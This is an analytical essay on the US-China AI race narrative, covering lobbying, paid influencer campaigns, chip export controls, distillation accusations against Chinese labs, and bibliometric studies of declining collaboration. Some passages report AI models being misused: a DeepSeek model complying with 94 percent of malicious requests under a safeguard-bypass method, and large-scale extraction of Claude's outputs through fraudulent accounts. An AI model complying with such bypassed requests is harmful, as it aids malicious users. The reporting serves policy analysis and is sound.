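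In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In its comments on the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, which is critical of large technology companies, say that companies across the industry first used the race story to resist regulation and now also use it to seek state support.

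Politicians of both parties repeat the argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a May 2025 Senate hearing where Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China and Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that David Sacks, until recently the White House's "AI czar", warned in June 2026 that overregulation could make the United States lose a lead of six to nine months. Transformer describes David Sacks as an investor in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

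This evidence shows that executives used the race story and often got what they asked for. It does not show that they disbelieved the story, and Transformer accepts that some sincerely believe it. It also does not show that the story changed many decisions. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but the technology was improving so fast that the request might well have risen regardless of what Scale and Palantir said. Measuring the effect of mentioning China would require comparing the executives' requests with similar ones that did not mention it.

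The critics have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving also funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that seem to have influenced the Biden administration's chip controls.

### Paid messages for the public

The clearest evidence of motive is a paid influencer campaign that the journalist Taylor Lorenz exposed in May 2026 in WIRED's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers*. The marketing agency SM4 had mistakenly invited Lorenz to take part. SM4 was working for Build American AI, a "dark-money" group, which can keep its donors secret. The group has ties to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections) whose supporters include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The super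 PAC said in April that it had $140 million in contributions and commitments.

In the campaign's first phase, lifestyle influencers praised American AI. One of them, who has 1.4 million followers, labelled her post as an advertisement but did not name the sponsor. In the second phase, which was about China, agencies offered influencers fees such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. In the sample script, the speaker has "just learned" that China is trying to beat America in AI and worries that China could get data about the speaker's children and take American jobs. An SM4 employee told Lorenz that the client wanted influencers to say why beating China was so important. Several other influencers confirmed receiving similar offers. A spokesperson for Leading the Future defended the campaign as an answer to "dark money doomer groups" that had spent millions on misinformation.

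In this case, unlike in most of Transformer's examples, someone scripted the fear and paid for it per video. Nobody has shown that the videos changed many minds, and the industry's election advertising suggests that its strategists doubted the story's appeal to voters. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Both appealed to party loyalty and neither mentioned China. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that by late October the AI super PACs were changing tactics because voters in both parties had turned against AI.

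### Chip sellers on the other side

Companies that sell chips oppose the export controls that many people who warn about China support. Nvidia has called the controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, has opposed tightening them. David Sacks similarly argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. The Trump administration's 2025 decision to let Nvidia resume H20 sales angered national-security experts in Washington, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025).

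Someone has probably paid to spread this message too. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had likely taken money over more than a year to promote articles friendly to the AI industry, though the investigators inferred most of the payments. Some of the articles defended chip sales to China. Most of the posts carried no sign of sponsorship, but one disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI.

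Anthropic, which sells no chips, has argued for tighter controls. It describes a future in which Washington leaves loopholes open, Chinese companies catch up or pull ahead, and authoritarian governments set the rules for AI. Tighter controls would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. Nvidia and Anthropic argue for different policies, but each says its own is the way to win the race, and each would profit from it.

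### Who gains from the story in China

In China, the equivalent story is that the United States wants to contain the country and will fail. This story helps officials who want self-sufficiency and companies that sell domestic substitutes for American products. The July 2025 charge that Nvidia's H20 chip had a back door helped Chinese chipmakers whether or not it was true. A University of Technology Sydney analysis published two weeks later (UTS, 2025) made this point and predicted bans on government purchases and a harder push for domestic technology.

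State media can present almost anything Americans do as an attempt to contain China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to slow down, and some American politicians refused to consider it. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times* that September, quoted Chinese experts who saw both positions as attempts to contain China. If both count as containment, no American position on the speed of AI could be evidence against it. But the experts had a point about Amodei, who wants to preserve an American lead. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a US research group, also finds it incoherent for Anthropic to want global safety rules, which would require China's cooperation, while seeking to deny China chips.

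Chinese state media also used Lorenz's investigation. People's Daily's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) retold it under a headline about how the "U.S." hypes a Chinese AI threat, which attributed a private lobby's campaign to the whole country. *Washington's acute AI paradox* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, accused Americans of blaming China while distilling Chinese models. American companies also accuse Chinese companies of distilling their models.

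There is less evidence from China than from the United States. American lobbyists and super PACs have to file public reports, which journalists can use to trace the money. China has no comparable disclosure, and an editor at a state newspaper may be following instructions regardless of what the editor believes. It is therefore easier to see who benefits from the containment story than to show that a particular company or ministry promoted it for that reason.

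Each country's race story also helps sustain the other's. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when Washington published its AI Action Plan. The plan's first line says the United States is in a race for global dominance, and a Chinese participant at the conference said this line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

### How the predictions differ

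If Americans misjudge China because they have lost their sources, people who lost the same sources should make similar mistakes whatever their line of work, and good information should reduce those mistakes. If commercial and political interests cause the mistakes, they should tend to serve the speaker and persist after contrary facts are published, for as long as someone can use them.

Some errors do seem to serve the interests of the people who make them. Amodei wrote in 2025 that even if the two countries' AI were equally good, China could probably direct more talent and capital to military uses. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies how technologies spread, disputes this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He points out that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and that the American military probably leads the world in using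 private companies for cloud computing. If Ding is right, Amodei's mistake strengthens the case for the export controls that Anthropic wants. But Anthropic also refuses Chinese-owned customers, while Nvidia has dealt with Chinese buyers for years, so a difference in contact could explain why Anthropic is more alarmed than Nvidia. Zuckerberg's warnings about the Chinese threat are harder to explain by a lack of contact, because he had recently courted Beijing in person, and he made them when senators were considering new rules for his company.

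The claim that China is behind opposition to US data centres has continued to circulate after being corrected. As the opposition grew in 2026, rich technology investors began to say that China was paying the protesters, "despite a lack of evidence", according to WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that experts called the idea that China was meaningfully driving the opposition far-fetched. Fox News apologised on air after the Canadian investor Kevin O'Leary claimed on the network that Chinese money was behind groups in Utah, China Daily reported in early August. On 24 August the conservative site Townhall published *The CCP Is Fueling America's War on AI Data Centers* (Bolt, 2026), whose headline added that it was working.

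Bolt wrote about a Chinese campaign to amplify the opposition, not about Chinese funding for it, so this may not be a case of a claim being repeated after it was corrected. Such repetition is also weaker evidence than it seems because, on Jervis's account, sincere people will also explain away facts that do not fit. Stronger evidence would be that people with a stake in a claim kept repeating it after a correction while people without one dropped it.

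Another test is whether the race story weakens when interests change. On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed. The next day Trump told reporters in Ireland that he wanted to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge. If AI companies alone had sustained the race story, it should have weakened when three of their best-known leaders called for a slowdown. Defenders of the interest explanation can reply that other companies still wanted the story, since Zuckerberg had written in August supporting measures to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and that politicians have their own uses for it. But almost any claim about China benefits somebody, so the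 explanation can fail a test only if its supporters say in advance who will keep repeating a claim and who will drop it.

### Sincere and well-informed believers

People who tell the race story only for effect should drop it in private. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with President Biden's senior officials came back to China. Background conversations with reporters are not quite private, but these suggest that the officials meant what they said. According to Transformer, several of those behind the 2022 chip controls had come from research institutes, and one had studied existential risk at Oxford. The controls cost Nvidia sales, and the officials' conviction explains them better than profit does.

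Officials can also check what companies tell them. They have intelligence reports that lobbyists never see, and at least one official recognised Altman's 2017 warning as a sales pitch. But not all officials are equally independent. Among Trump's top AI appointees, Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI and Sriram Krishnan a partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

A company with a commercial interest in a claim can still be right about it. OpenAI needs data centres and would benefit if the public distrusted opponents of data centres. But its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a covert network of Chinese origin that had campaigned against American data centres, and the company banned ChatGPT accounts linked to the network. Unlike outside critics, OpenAI can see how people use its accounts. Writers at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, go much further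 and accuse Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who proposed a moratorium on AI data centres, of unwittingly helping Beijing. A covert network's posts do not show that either politician, or any resident who objects to a data centre, got the idea from China.

The race story can also harm the companies that tell it. The Internet Governance Project argues that tying AI to national security encourages the government to review and license American models as well as to keep foreigners out. A company that only wanted to escape regulation would take a considerable risk by telling Washington that its product could decide a war.

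## The view that the rivalry is real and the restrictions are worth their cost

A state may be right to fear its rival. In Jervis's deterrence model, the rival wants more than it has and will take it if it expects to lose little by doing so, so concessions only encourage it to demand more. The usual example is the Munich agreement of 1938, in which Britain and France let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia in the hope of satisfying Hitler. He concluded that they would not fight for Poland either. Misjudgement can start a war in this model too, but the dangerous mistake is for the aggressor to underestimate how firmly others will resist.

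The deterrence and spiral models imply opposite policies. Selling China better chips would reassure a frightened government but strengthen a hostile one. Openness to visiting engineers carries the same risk. Jervis thought that each model fitted some conflicts, depending on what the rival wanted. If China's aims are hostile, Americans would still be afraid even if they understood those aims perfectly, and more contact would not slow the race.

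Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May, is the fullest statement of this view by an AI company. It sets out two scenarios for AI leadership. In the first, tighter controls give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the second, Chinese companies stay a few months behind and the Chinese state adopts AI faster. As evidence of China's aims, the paper cites the surveillance of minorities in Xinjiang, the hacking of foreign companies and agencies, and the Chinese army's plan to use AI to overtake the American military. It also argues that authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out repression, and that powerful AI could remove that limit.

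The evidence of repression inside China is strong, but it shows less about what Beijing would do abroad with better AI. American intelligence agencies judged in 2025 that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. But Washington openly wants the same position, so the ambition alone does not show that Beijing is the kind of rival the deterrence model describes.

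### Self-reliance before the chip controls

*Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that China's drive to make its own chips began before the American controls that critics often say caused it. Beijing set up a national chip fund in 2014 and included chips in its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year, while American controls on semiconductors took shape only after 2019. In 2006, a 15-year science plan had already set a target of cutting China's dependence on foreign technology to below 30 percent.

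Some of FDD's evidence dates from after the US restrictions began, which is too late to support its argument. It quotes the five-year plan for 2021–25, which Beijing wrote after Washington had cut Huawei off from American suppliers. The Communist Party also gave scientific self-reliance a more central place in national strategy after that, in October 2020.

China's policy predates the controls, so the controls did not create it, but this timing does not show that the policy was aggressive. The passage FDD quotes from Made in China 2025 links domestic chips to information security. Edward Snowden had revealed the extent of American electronic spying two years before the plan appeared. A government that feared dependence on a rival would have wanted its own chips as much as one preparing for a conflict would, so both of Jervis's models can explain the policy.

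The controls may still have made China try harder. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House Select Committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party in April 2026 that the Trump administration's measures against Huawei, and then the Biden administration's chip controls, had pushed China's effort "into high gear". Chan's *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026) puts Chinese chips at nearly 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025 and Nvidia's share before 2023 at 90 percent or more. Chan accepts that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but thinks they may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term. Even Turkel, who supports well-aimed controls, accepts in *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race* that China responded by accelerating its own production.

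Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. This estimate is compatible with Chan's figures, since Chinese companies can take over their home market while falling further behind in total compute. Which of these trends matters more depends partly on how soon AI changes the balance of power. Jeffrey Ding argues in ChinAI that the drawbacks of controls matter more if that takes a decade or longer, because China would by then have its own supply of chips. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, in which case a delay of a year or two would matter a great deal.

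FDD also predicts that Beijing would not allow lasting dependence on American chips even if Washington lifted the controls. Beijing's reluctance to allow H200 imports in 2026 seems to support this prediction. But by then Washington had stopped and restarted chip sales within a few months, which would have put off any cautious buyer.

### The army, the law and lopsided exchange

Supporters of restriction doubt that any Chinese AI company can be purely civilian. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, and rules in force since 2021 require companies to report software flaws in their products to the government. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like its Claude Mythos Preview, which can find such flaws and combine them into an attack, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first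 access to it. Ding grants that this argument has some validity but cites a study that found the 2021 rules vague about whom they cover and how serious a flaw must be before companies have to report it.

There is more direct evidence that the army uses commercial AI. Just Security cites researchers who found dozens of military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. It also quotes American officials saying that the company "has willingly provided" support to military and intelligence operations. A chip sold to a Chinese developer could therefore help the army even if it stays in a civilian data centre.

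How much it would help is less clear. Anthropic says that a government could field a new military capability within weeks. Ding found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics, but electricity may be a poor guide if armies can adopt AI as a software update. In a forthcoming paper, Ding also reports that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and staff efficiently between civilian and military work.

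Exchange also favoured China, both in student numbers and in access to academic work. FDD adds that Chinese rules press foreign companies to disclose technology or work with local partners. On this view, the United States was giving away a great deal and learning little, so it would lose little by closing most channels.

But student numbers are a poor measure of knowledge. Scharre reported that most Chinese undergraduates who go to the United States for a doctorate stay there. Their work then benefits American laboratories. If few Americans learned about Chinese AI firsthand, each one was hard to replace. The imbalance in student numbers is a better argument for screening Chinese visitors to sensitive laboratories than for discouraging Americans from going to China.

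### The distillation accusations

In 2026 American companies gave supporters of the restrictions a new argument by accusing Chinese developers of distilling their models on a large scale. In February OpenAI told the House Select Committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of OpenAI's models automatically and had disguised where the requests came from. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Lawfare, Google described an attack on its Gemini model involving 100,000 queries.

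Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. Its evidence included internet addresses, shared payment methods and identical patterns of use across accounts. It said that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that the timing of MiniMax's campaign fitted the company's published plans. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

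The US government took up the accusation. On 16 April the House Select Committee held a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", where one witness, Yusuf Mahmood, described distillation as part of a broader effort by Chinese companies and state-backed operatives to steal American AI. A week later, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told federal agencies that groups based mostly in China were running "industrial-scale campaigns". In June, Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* reported that Anthropic had accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of an even larger campaign of more than 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks.

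After Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July, American officials accused the company of stealing intellectual property and threatened sanctions, but several researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that Moonshot had distilled the model (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). At the end of September, however, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

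By then the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had issued a joint advisory. It named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.ai and listed the American models each company had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. They were more cautious about Beijing's role, saying only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

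Beijing denied the charge and defended distillation. In its reply over Kimi K3, the commerce ministry said that the accusations lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models (CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*). It did not name the companies. After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique used worldwide and threatened countermeasures (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The foreign ministry credited Chinese progress to "high-level technological self-reliance" (ABC News, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

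The accusations are probably true in outline. Three competing American companies reported similar campaigns, and Anthropic says that other companies saw some of the same actors on their systems. But outsiders cannot examine the account records, and Anthropic has an interest in the accusations being believed, because it competes with the companies it accuses and has long wanted tighter controls.

The benefit to the Chinese companies is much less certain, and Just Security admits that it is difficult to measure from outside. DeepSeek reported fine-tuning its R1 model on about 800,000 examples, so even 150,000 good answers from a stronger model could be useful at that stage of training, though they could not replace the trillions of words a model learns from first. Chan told the House committee that distillation does not fully explain Chinese progress and that Chinese laboratories have published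 genuine innovations, which is hard to reconcile with the agencies' word "core". Ding points out that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had pirated books. The settlement weakens Anthropic's standing to complain but does not change what DeepSeek or Moonshot did.

Supporters of restriction think distillation explains why Chinese models have stayed close to American ones despite the chip controls. Smuggling is another explanation. FDD argued in 2025 that the controls need not stop all smuggling, because smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches that are hard to build into a large system. That argument now looks too confident, given a case Anthropic mentions in which federal prosecutors charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China.

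The better evidence that restrictions can slow Chinese developers comes from November 2026, when the new rule on rented chips coincided with American companies' efforts to stop distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing abroad.

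### Does a lead buy caution?

Anthropic's paper also uses the usual worry about races as a reason to want a large American lead. If Chinese companies are level or close behind, it argues, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. A large lead would leave time for testing and regulation. The paper adds that talks with China on AI safety have the best prospects when the United States is well ahead.

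Most of the evidence in the paper is about how careful Chinese developers are. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In American government tests using a common method of bypassing a model's safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures suggest that Chinese developers take less care, which is a good reason not to want them in the lead, but they do not show that American developers take more care when their lead is longer.

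American companies would also still compete with one another if they had a lead over China. Anthropic itself rejects the word "race" because the contest has no finish line. If so, it is never safe to give up part of the lead for extra testing, because each month of testing shortens the lead and the next model will need testing too.

A lead makes a race less intense only if the country behind accepts its position. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote, in response to Mythos Preview, that China was still sharpening swords while its opponent had mounted a Gatling gun. Anthropic presents this as a sign of how far ahead American AI is, but it also reads like an argument for China to hurry. Ding, who doubts that a large American lead is necessarily safer, says tighter chip controls would undermine cooperation on safety, especially if the two countries later wanted to use the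 chips themselves to verify an agreement.

The nuclear precedent is not encouraging either. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic weapons, proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb three years later. The two countries first agreed to limit their strategic missiles in 1972, when the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. Beijing might behave differently, particularly if, as Chan believes, it is less interested in AGI than Washington assumes. But in that case the United States would have less need for a long lead.

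### What supporters make of lost information

Supporters of the restrictions rarely deny that the United States loses information as a result, but they rarely discuss the loss. FDD answers five objections to export controls, none of which concerns a poorer understanding of China. Anthropic admits that estimates of the American lead are "necessarily uncertain" and wants safety talks with Chinese experts to continue where possible. Just Security proposes putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List but exempting discussions of AI safety and risk. Both proposals imply that some contact is worth keeping, but neither estimates the value of the contact that is lost.

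They also do not argue at any length that intelligence agencies could replace the lost sources, although they rely on those agencies' judgements. Much of their other evidence comes from public Chinese sources. The studies of military procurement used contract notices, and both FDD and Anthropic cite Chinese technology executives to show that the controls hurt. Those executives may become more careful about what they say as Beijing tightens its rules on secrecy and travel.

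The best defence of accepting the loss of information is that having it would not change the policy. If Beijing would use any advantage to do harm, Washington should deny it advanced chips whether Chinese models are three months behind or twelve. This argument holds for a blanket ban but not for the targeted controls that FDD recommends, which depend on knowing what China cannot make for itself. American officials have been wrong about that. According to Turkel, the Commerce Department said Huawei could not produce the advanced chips for its Mate 60 phones at scale, and the company went on to sell at least 30 million of the phones.

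Anthropic argues that people who did not know about distillation took China's rapid progress as proof that the controls had failed. By this argument, Americans drew the wrong conclusion from openly published Chinese models, and Anthropic corrected it using its own account records. Those records also gave Anthropic an unusual view of a competitor. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could see which skills the developers wanted to copy. American companies will lose that view if they succeed in shutting Chinese developers out.

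## How much joint research and mutual citation have fallen

Papers written jointly by American and Chinese scientists peaked at about 55,000 in 2017 and fell to about 45,000 by 2022. Simon and Wagner, who take these figures from the US National Science Foundation, found a similar drop of nearly 20 percent between 2017 and 2024 in a second database. Over the same seven years, American papers with co-authors in the European Union rose by 21 percent and those with co-authors in India nearly doubled, so American scientists remained interested in foreign partners generally. Papers take years to write and publish, so the counts probably understate how far cooperation has fallen by now.

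These figures cover all of science, and the counts for AI alone are less complete. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that joint AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. The number rose by only 2.1 percent in 2021, the smallest increase of the period, but it was still rising four years after joint science as a whole had peaked. The paper also links a later fall in international machine-learning papers, between 2020 and 2024, to less collaboration between the two countries.

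Simon and Wagner report a much steeper fall in one part of AI, with joint papers on "advanced neural network applications" dropping by 54 percent over a decade. They see this as a sign that scientists are abandoning sensitive subjects. But joint papers on urban transport and on treating water by oxidation each fell by about 46 percent, and water treatment is not usually considered sensitive. Papers on topic modelling, an older way of sorting texts by subject, fell by 51 percent, probably in part because newer language models replaced it. Some of the decline in any one subject may therefore reflect changing research interests.

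The strongest rival explanation for the overall decline is that Chinese scientists need foreign partners less because they can now find suitable ones in China. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) shows that the share of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 fields it examined, including drops of 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 points in psychology. If American security policy were the main cause, the share should have fallen more in engineering than in psychology.

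The growth of Chinese science explains a falling share of joint papers better than a falling number, because Chinese science was also growing fast before 2017, and the number of joint papers with Americans grew with it. Growth also doesn't explain why collaboration with Americans declined while collaboration with Europeans did not. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, found that the average share of European co-authors on Chinese researchers' papers has risen steadily since 2005. The American share rose more steeply at first, then fell sharply from 2018. China's growth probably made American partners easier to give up, and American pressure gave scientists a reason to do so.

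### A gap that opened in the 2000s

When researchers in two countries publish more papers, they usually write more together too, regardless of relations between their governments. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, tried to remove this effect. Using 1,992,760 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 and 1.2 million other papers that cite them, they counted how many papers researchers from each pair of countries wrote together each year and how often they cited each other.

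They use France to illustrate the problem. In 2021 French authors wrote 198 AI papers with Italians and 52 with Tunisians. The 198 papers made up about 5 percent of Italy's international collaborations, but the 52 made up almost 15 percent of Tunisia's. France was a more important partner for Tunisia than for Italy, although the raw counts suggest the opposite.

Gallo and colleagues accounted for differences in countries' size with a null model, which estimates how many links each pair of countries would have if partnerships formed at random. Suppose scientists write 1,000 international papers in a year, each with authors from two countries, so that there are 2,000 places to fill. Country A fills 400 of them, country B fills another 400, and smaller countries fill the rest. A's partners must come from the 1,600 places that A does not fill. B holds a quarter of those, so about 100 of A's 400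 papers would be with B by chance. If A and B actually wrote 90 papers together, that would be close to what their sizes predict.

Now suppose that some years later there are 2,000 international papers with 4,000 places, and that A and B fill 1,000 each. B fills a third of the places open to A's partners, so chance predicts about 333 joint papers. If A and B wrote 200, the number of joint papers more than doubled, but it fell from 90 percent of the expected number to 60 percent.

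The actual model also keeps each country's number of partner countries about the same. Gallo and colleagues generated 500 random networks for each year and measured how many standard deviations the true count lay above or below the random average. Two other ways of randomising the links gave much the same results.

From 2008 to 2021, when the data end, the United States and China wrote more AI papers together, and cited each other more often, than any other pair of countries. Both numbers kept rising, but the expected numbers rose faster, and the shortfall has grown since the 2000s. In 2017–21 the United States had unusually strong research ties with 46 countries and China with 17, but not with each other. The results are in standard deviations, so they do not show how many joint papers are missing.

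The divergence was under way a decade or more before 2019, so the measures Washington and Beijing have taken since then cannot have started it. They may have widened it, but these data could hardly show that, because much of the work published in 2021 began before the pandemic and the chip controls came a year after the last paper in the dataset.

Gallo and colleagues write that the United States and China are "holding back" on collaboration, but their results for Europe suggest a less political explanation. The most productive members of the European Union, in which they include Britain, also moved further apart on the same measure, although German scientists, for example, were not being investigated for working with French ones. In the model, links between two large countries multiply quickly as both grow. Real scientists find many of their partners in their own country or among former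 colleagues, and a large country has plenty of both, so some of the gap between the United States and China may arise between any two countries that become very productive.

Information could also travel indirectly, through third countries. In the same data, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved closer to both the United States and China. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and further from China, while India, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and Poland did the reverse. A professor in Toronto or Paris who works with American and Chinese laboratories can tell each side a good deal about the other, although a second-hand account conveys much less than a year spent in the laboratory.

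### Why patents seem to show the opposite

Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, found little evidence of decoupling. They trained a language model to recognise AI patents and applied it to all those granted in the United States between 1976 and 2023 and in China between 2010 and 2023. It identified about 877,000 American and 652,000 Chinese AI patents. They then asked how readily patents in one country cite patents in the other, allowing for how many there are to cite. For Chinese patents, the index is

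(citations to US patents ÷ number of US patents) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ number of Chinese patents).

An index value of one means that Chinese inventors are as likely to cite a given American patent as a given Chinese one. Higher values mean that they favour American patents. Since about 2005, the index has risen both for Chinese citations of American patents and for American citations of Chinese patents, in AI and in other technologies.

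It has also risen unevenly. Chinese AI patents cite American patents more intensively than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese patents less intensively than other American patents do. Fang and colleagues conclude that Chinese inventors in AI depend on American work more than Americans depend on theirs. They contrast their findings with Han, Jiang and Mei's study of technology in general, which found that links between the two countries strengthened in the early 2000s and have weakened recently.

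Both teams adjust for China's growth, but one adjustment can make US–China ties look weaker and the other can make them look stronger. In the null model, more Chinese papers raise the expected number of joint US–China papers, so a shortfall appears if collaboration grows more slowly. In the patent index, more Chinese patents raise the expected number of citations among Chinese inventors, so if those citations don't keep pace, Chinese inventors seem to increasingly favour American patents.

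Suppose Chinese patents cite American patents 100 times and other Chinese patents 100 times, and the two countries have the same number of patents. The index is one. Later, Chinese patents cite American patents 100 times and Chinese ones 200 times, but there are now four times as many Chinese patents as American ones. The index has doubled to two, although the American share of the citations has fallen from a half to a third. If many of the new Chinese patents are of little use, as critics of China's patent subsidies say, the index will rise without Chinese engineers learning any more from the United States.

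Both results can therefore be right. Cooperation and citation between the two countries' scientists have not kept pace with their output, and Chinese inventors are still more likely to cite any given American patent than any given Chinese one, of which there are now very many. Inventors can also cite a patent without contacting its inventor, and patent examiners add some citations themselves.

Chinese patents include those that foreign companies take out in China. Microsoft, IBM and Google are among the ten largest holders of Chinese patents on language processing, so some of what looks like Chinese reliance on American technology may be American companies citing their own earlier work.

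The patent data extend two years beyond the data on papers but may be no more up to date. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sino-US S&T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows*, say a patent is usually granted about two years after the application. Many of the patents granted in 2023 would therefore have been filed in 2021, before Washington restricted the sale of advanced chips to all of China.

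Yang and colleagues tracked patent applications by American companies in China and by Chinese companies in the United States, on the assumption that knowledge crosses the border with the application. They followed applications month by month from 2015 to 2020 across 39,076 narrow fields of technology. After January 2018, when Washington imposed its first tariffs of the trade war, American applications in China fell by only about 5 percent, and Chinese applications in the United States barely changed.

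Yang and colleagues then used a machine-learning method to group the fields by how much applications had changed. American applications fell by roughly 48 percent in 11.8 percent of the fields, and Chinese applications fell by roughly 36 percent in 8.6 percent of them. (They give the falls as 66 and 45 percent because they read the logarithmic coefficients directly as percentages.) These falls were more likely in fields that draw heavily on basic science or in which China had nearly caught up.

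This would fit a policy aimed at a few sensitive technologies, which is how Yang and colleagues interpret it. But their method sorts fields by how much applications changed, so it will find some fields where they fell. It also found a group where they rose by a similar amount on the logarithmic scale. When Yang and colleagues compared American applications in the affected fields with those from other countries, the estimated fall ranged from 12 to 90 percent depending on the statistical model. The study is also not specific to AI. Companies usually apply for a foreign patent because they hope to sell something in that country, so fewer applications may reflect lost business more than lost knowledge.

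### What the investigations of scientists did

None of these studies can separate the effect of American policy from everything else that happened after 2017. Three others try to, by comparing people the tension affected with similar people it affected less. If the two groups had been changing in the same way before and one then fell behind, the difference is a reasonable estimate of the effect.

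Aghion and colleagues studied the China Initiative and related measures from 2018. They compared 23,662 scientists in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors with 17,858 who had relied on European ones, and followed both groups from 2013 to 2021. After 2018 the first group's papers with American partners fell by about 7 percent compared with the second group's papers with Europeans, and by about 14 percent in leading journals. The first group found new partners elsewhere, but they were less distinguished on average. Citations to all the first group's work fell by 6 percent, and their papers in leading journals fell by around 9 percent.

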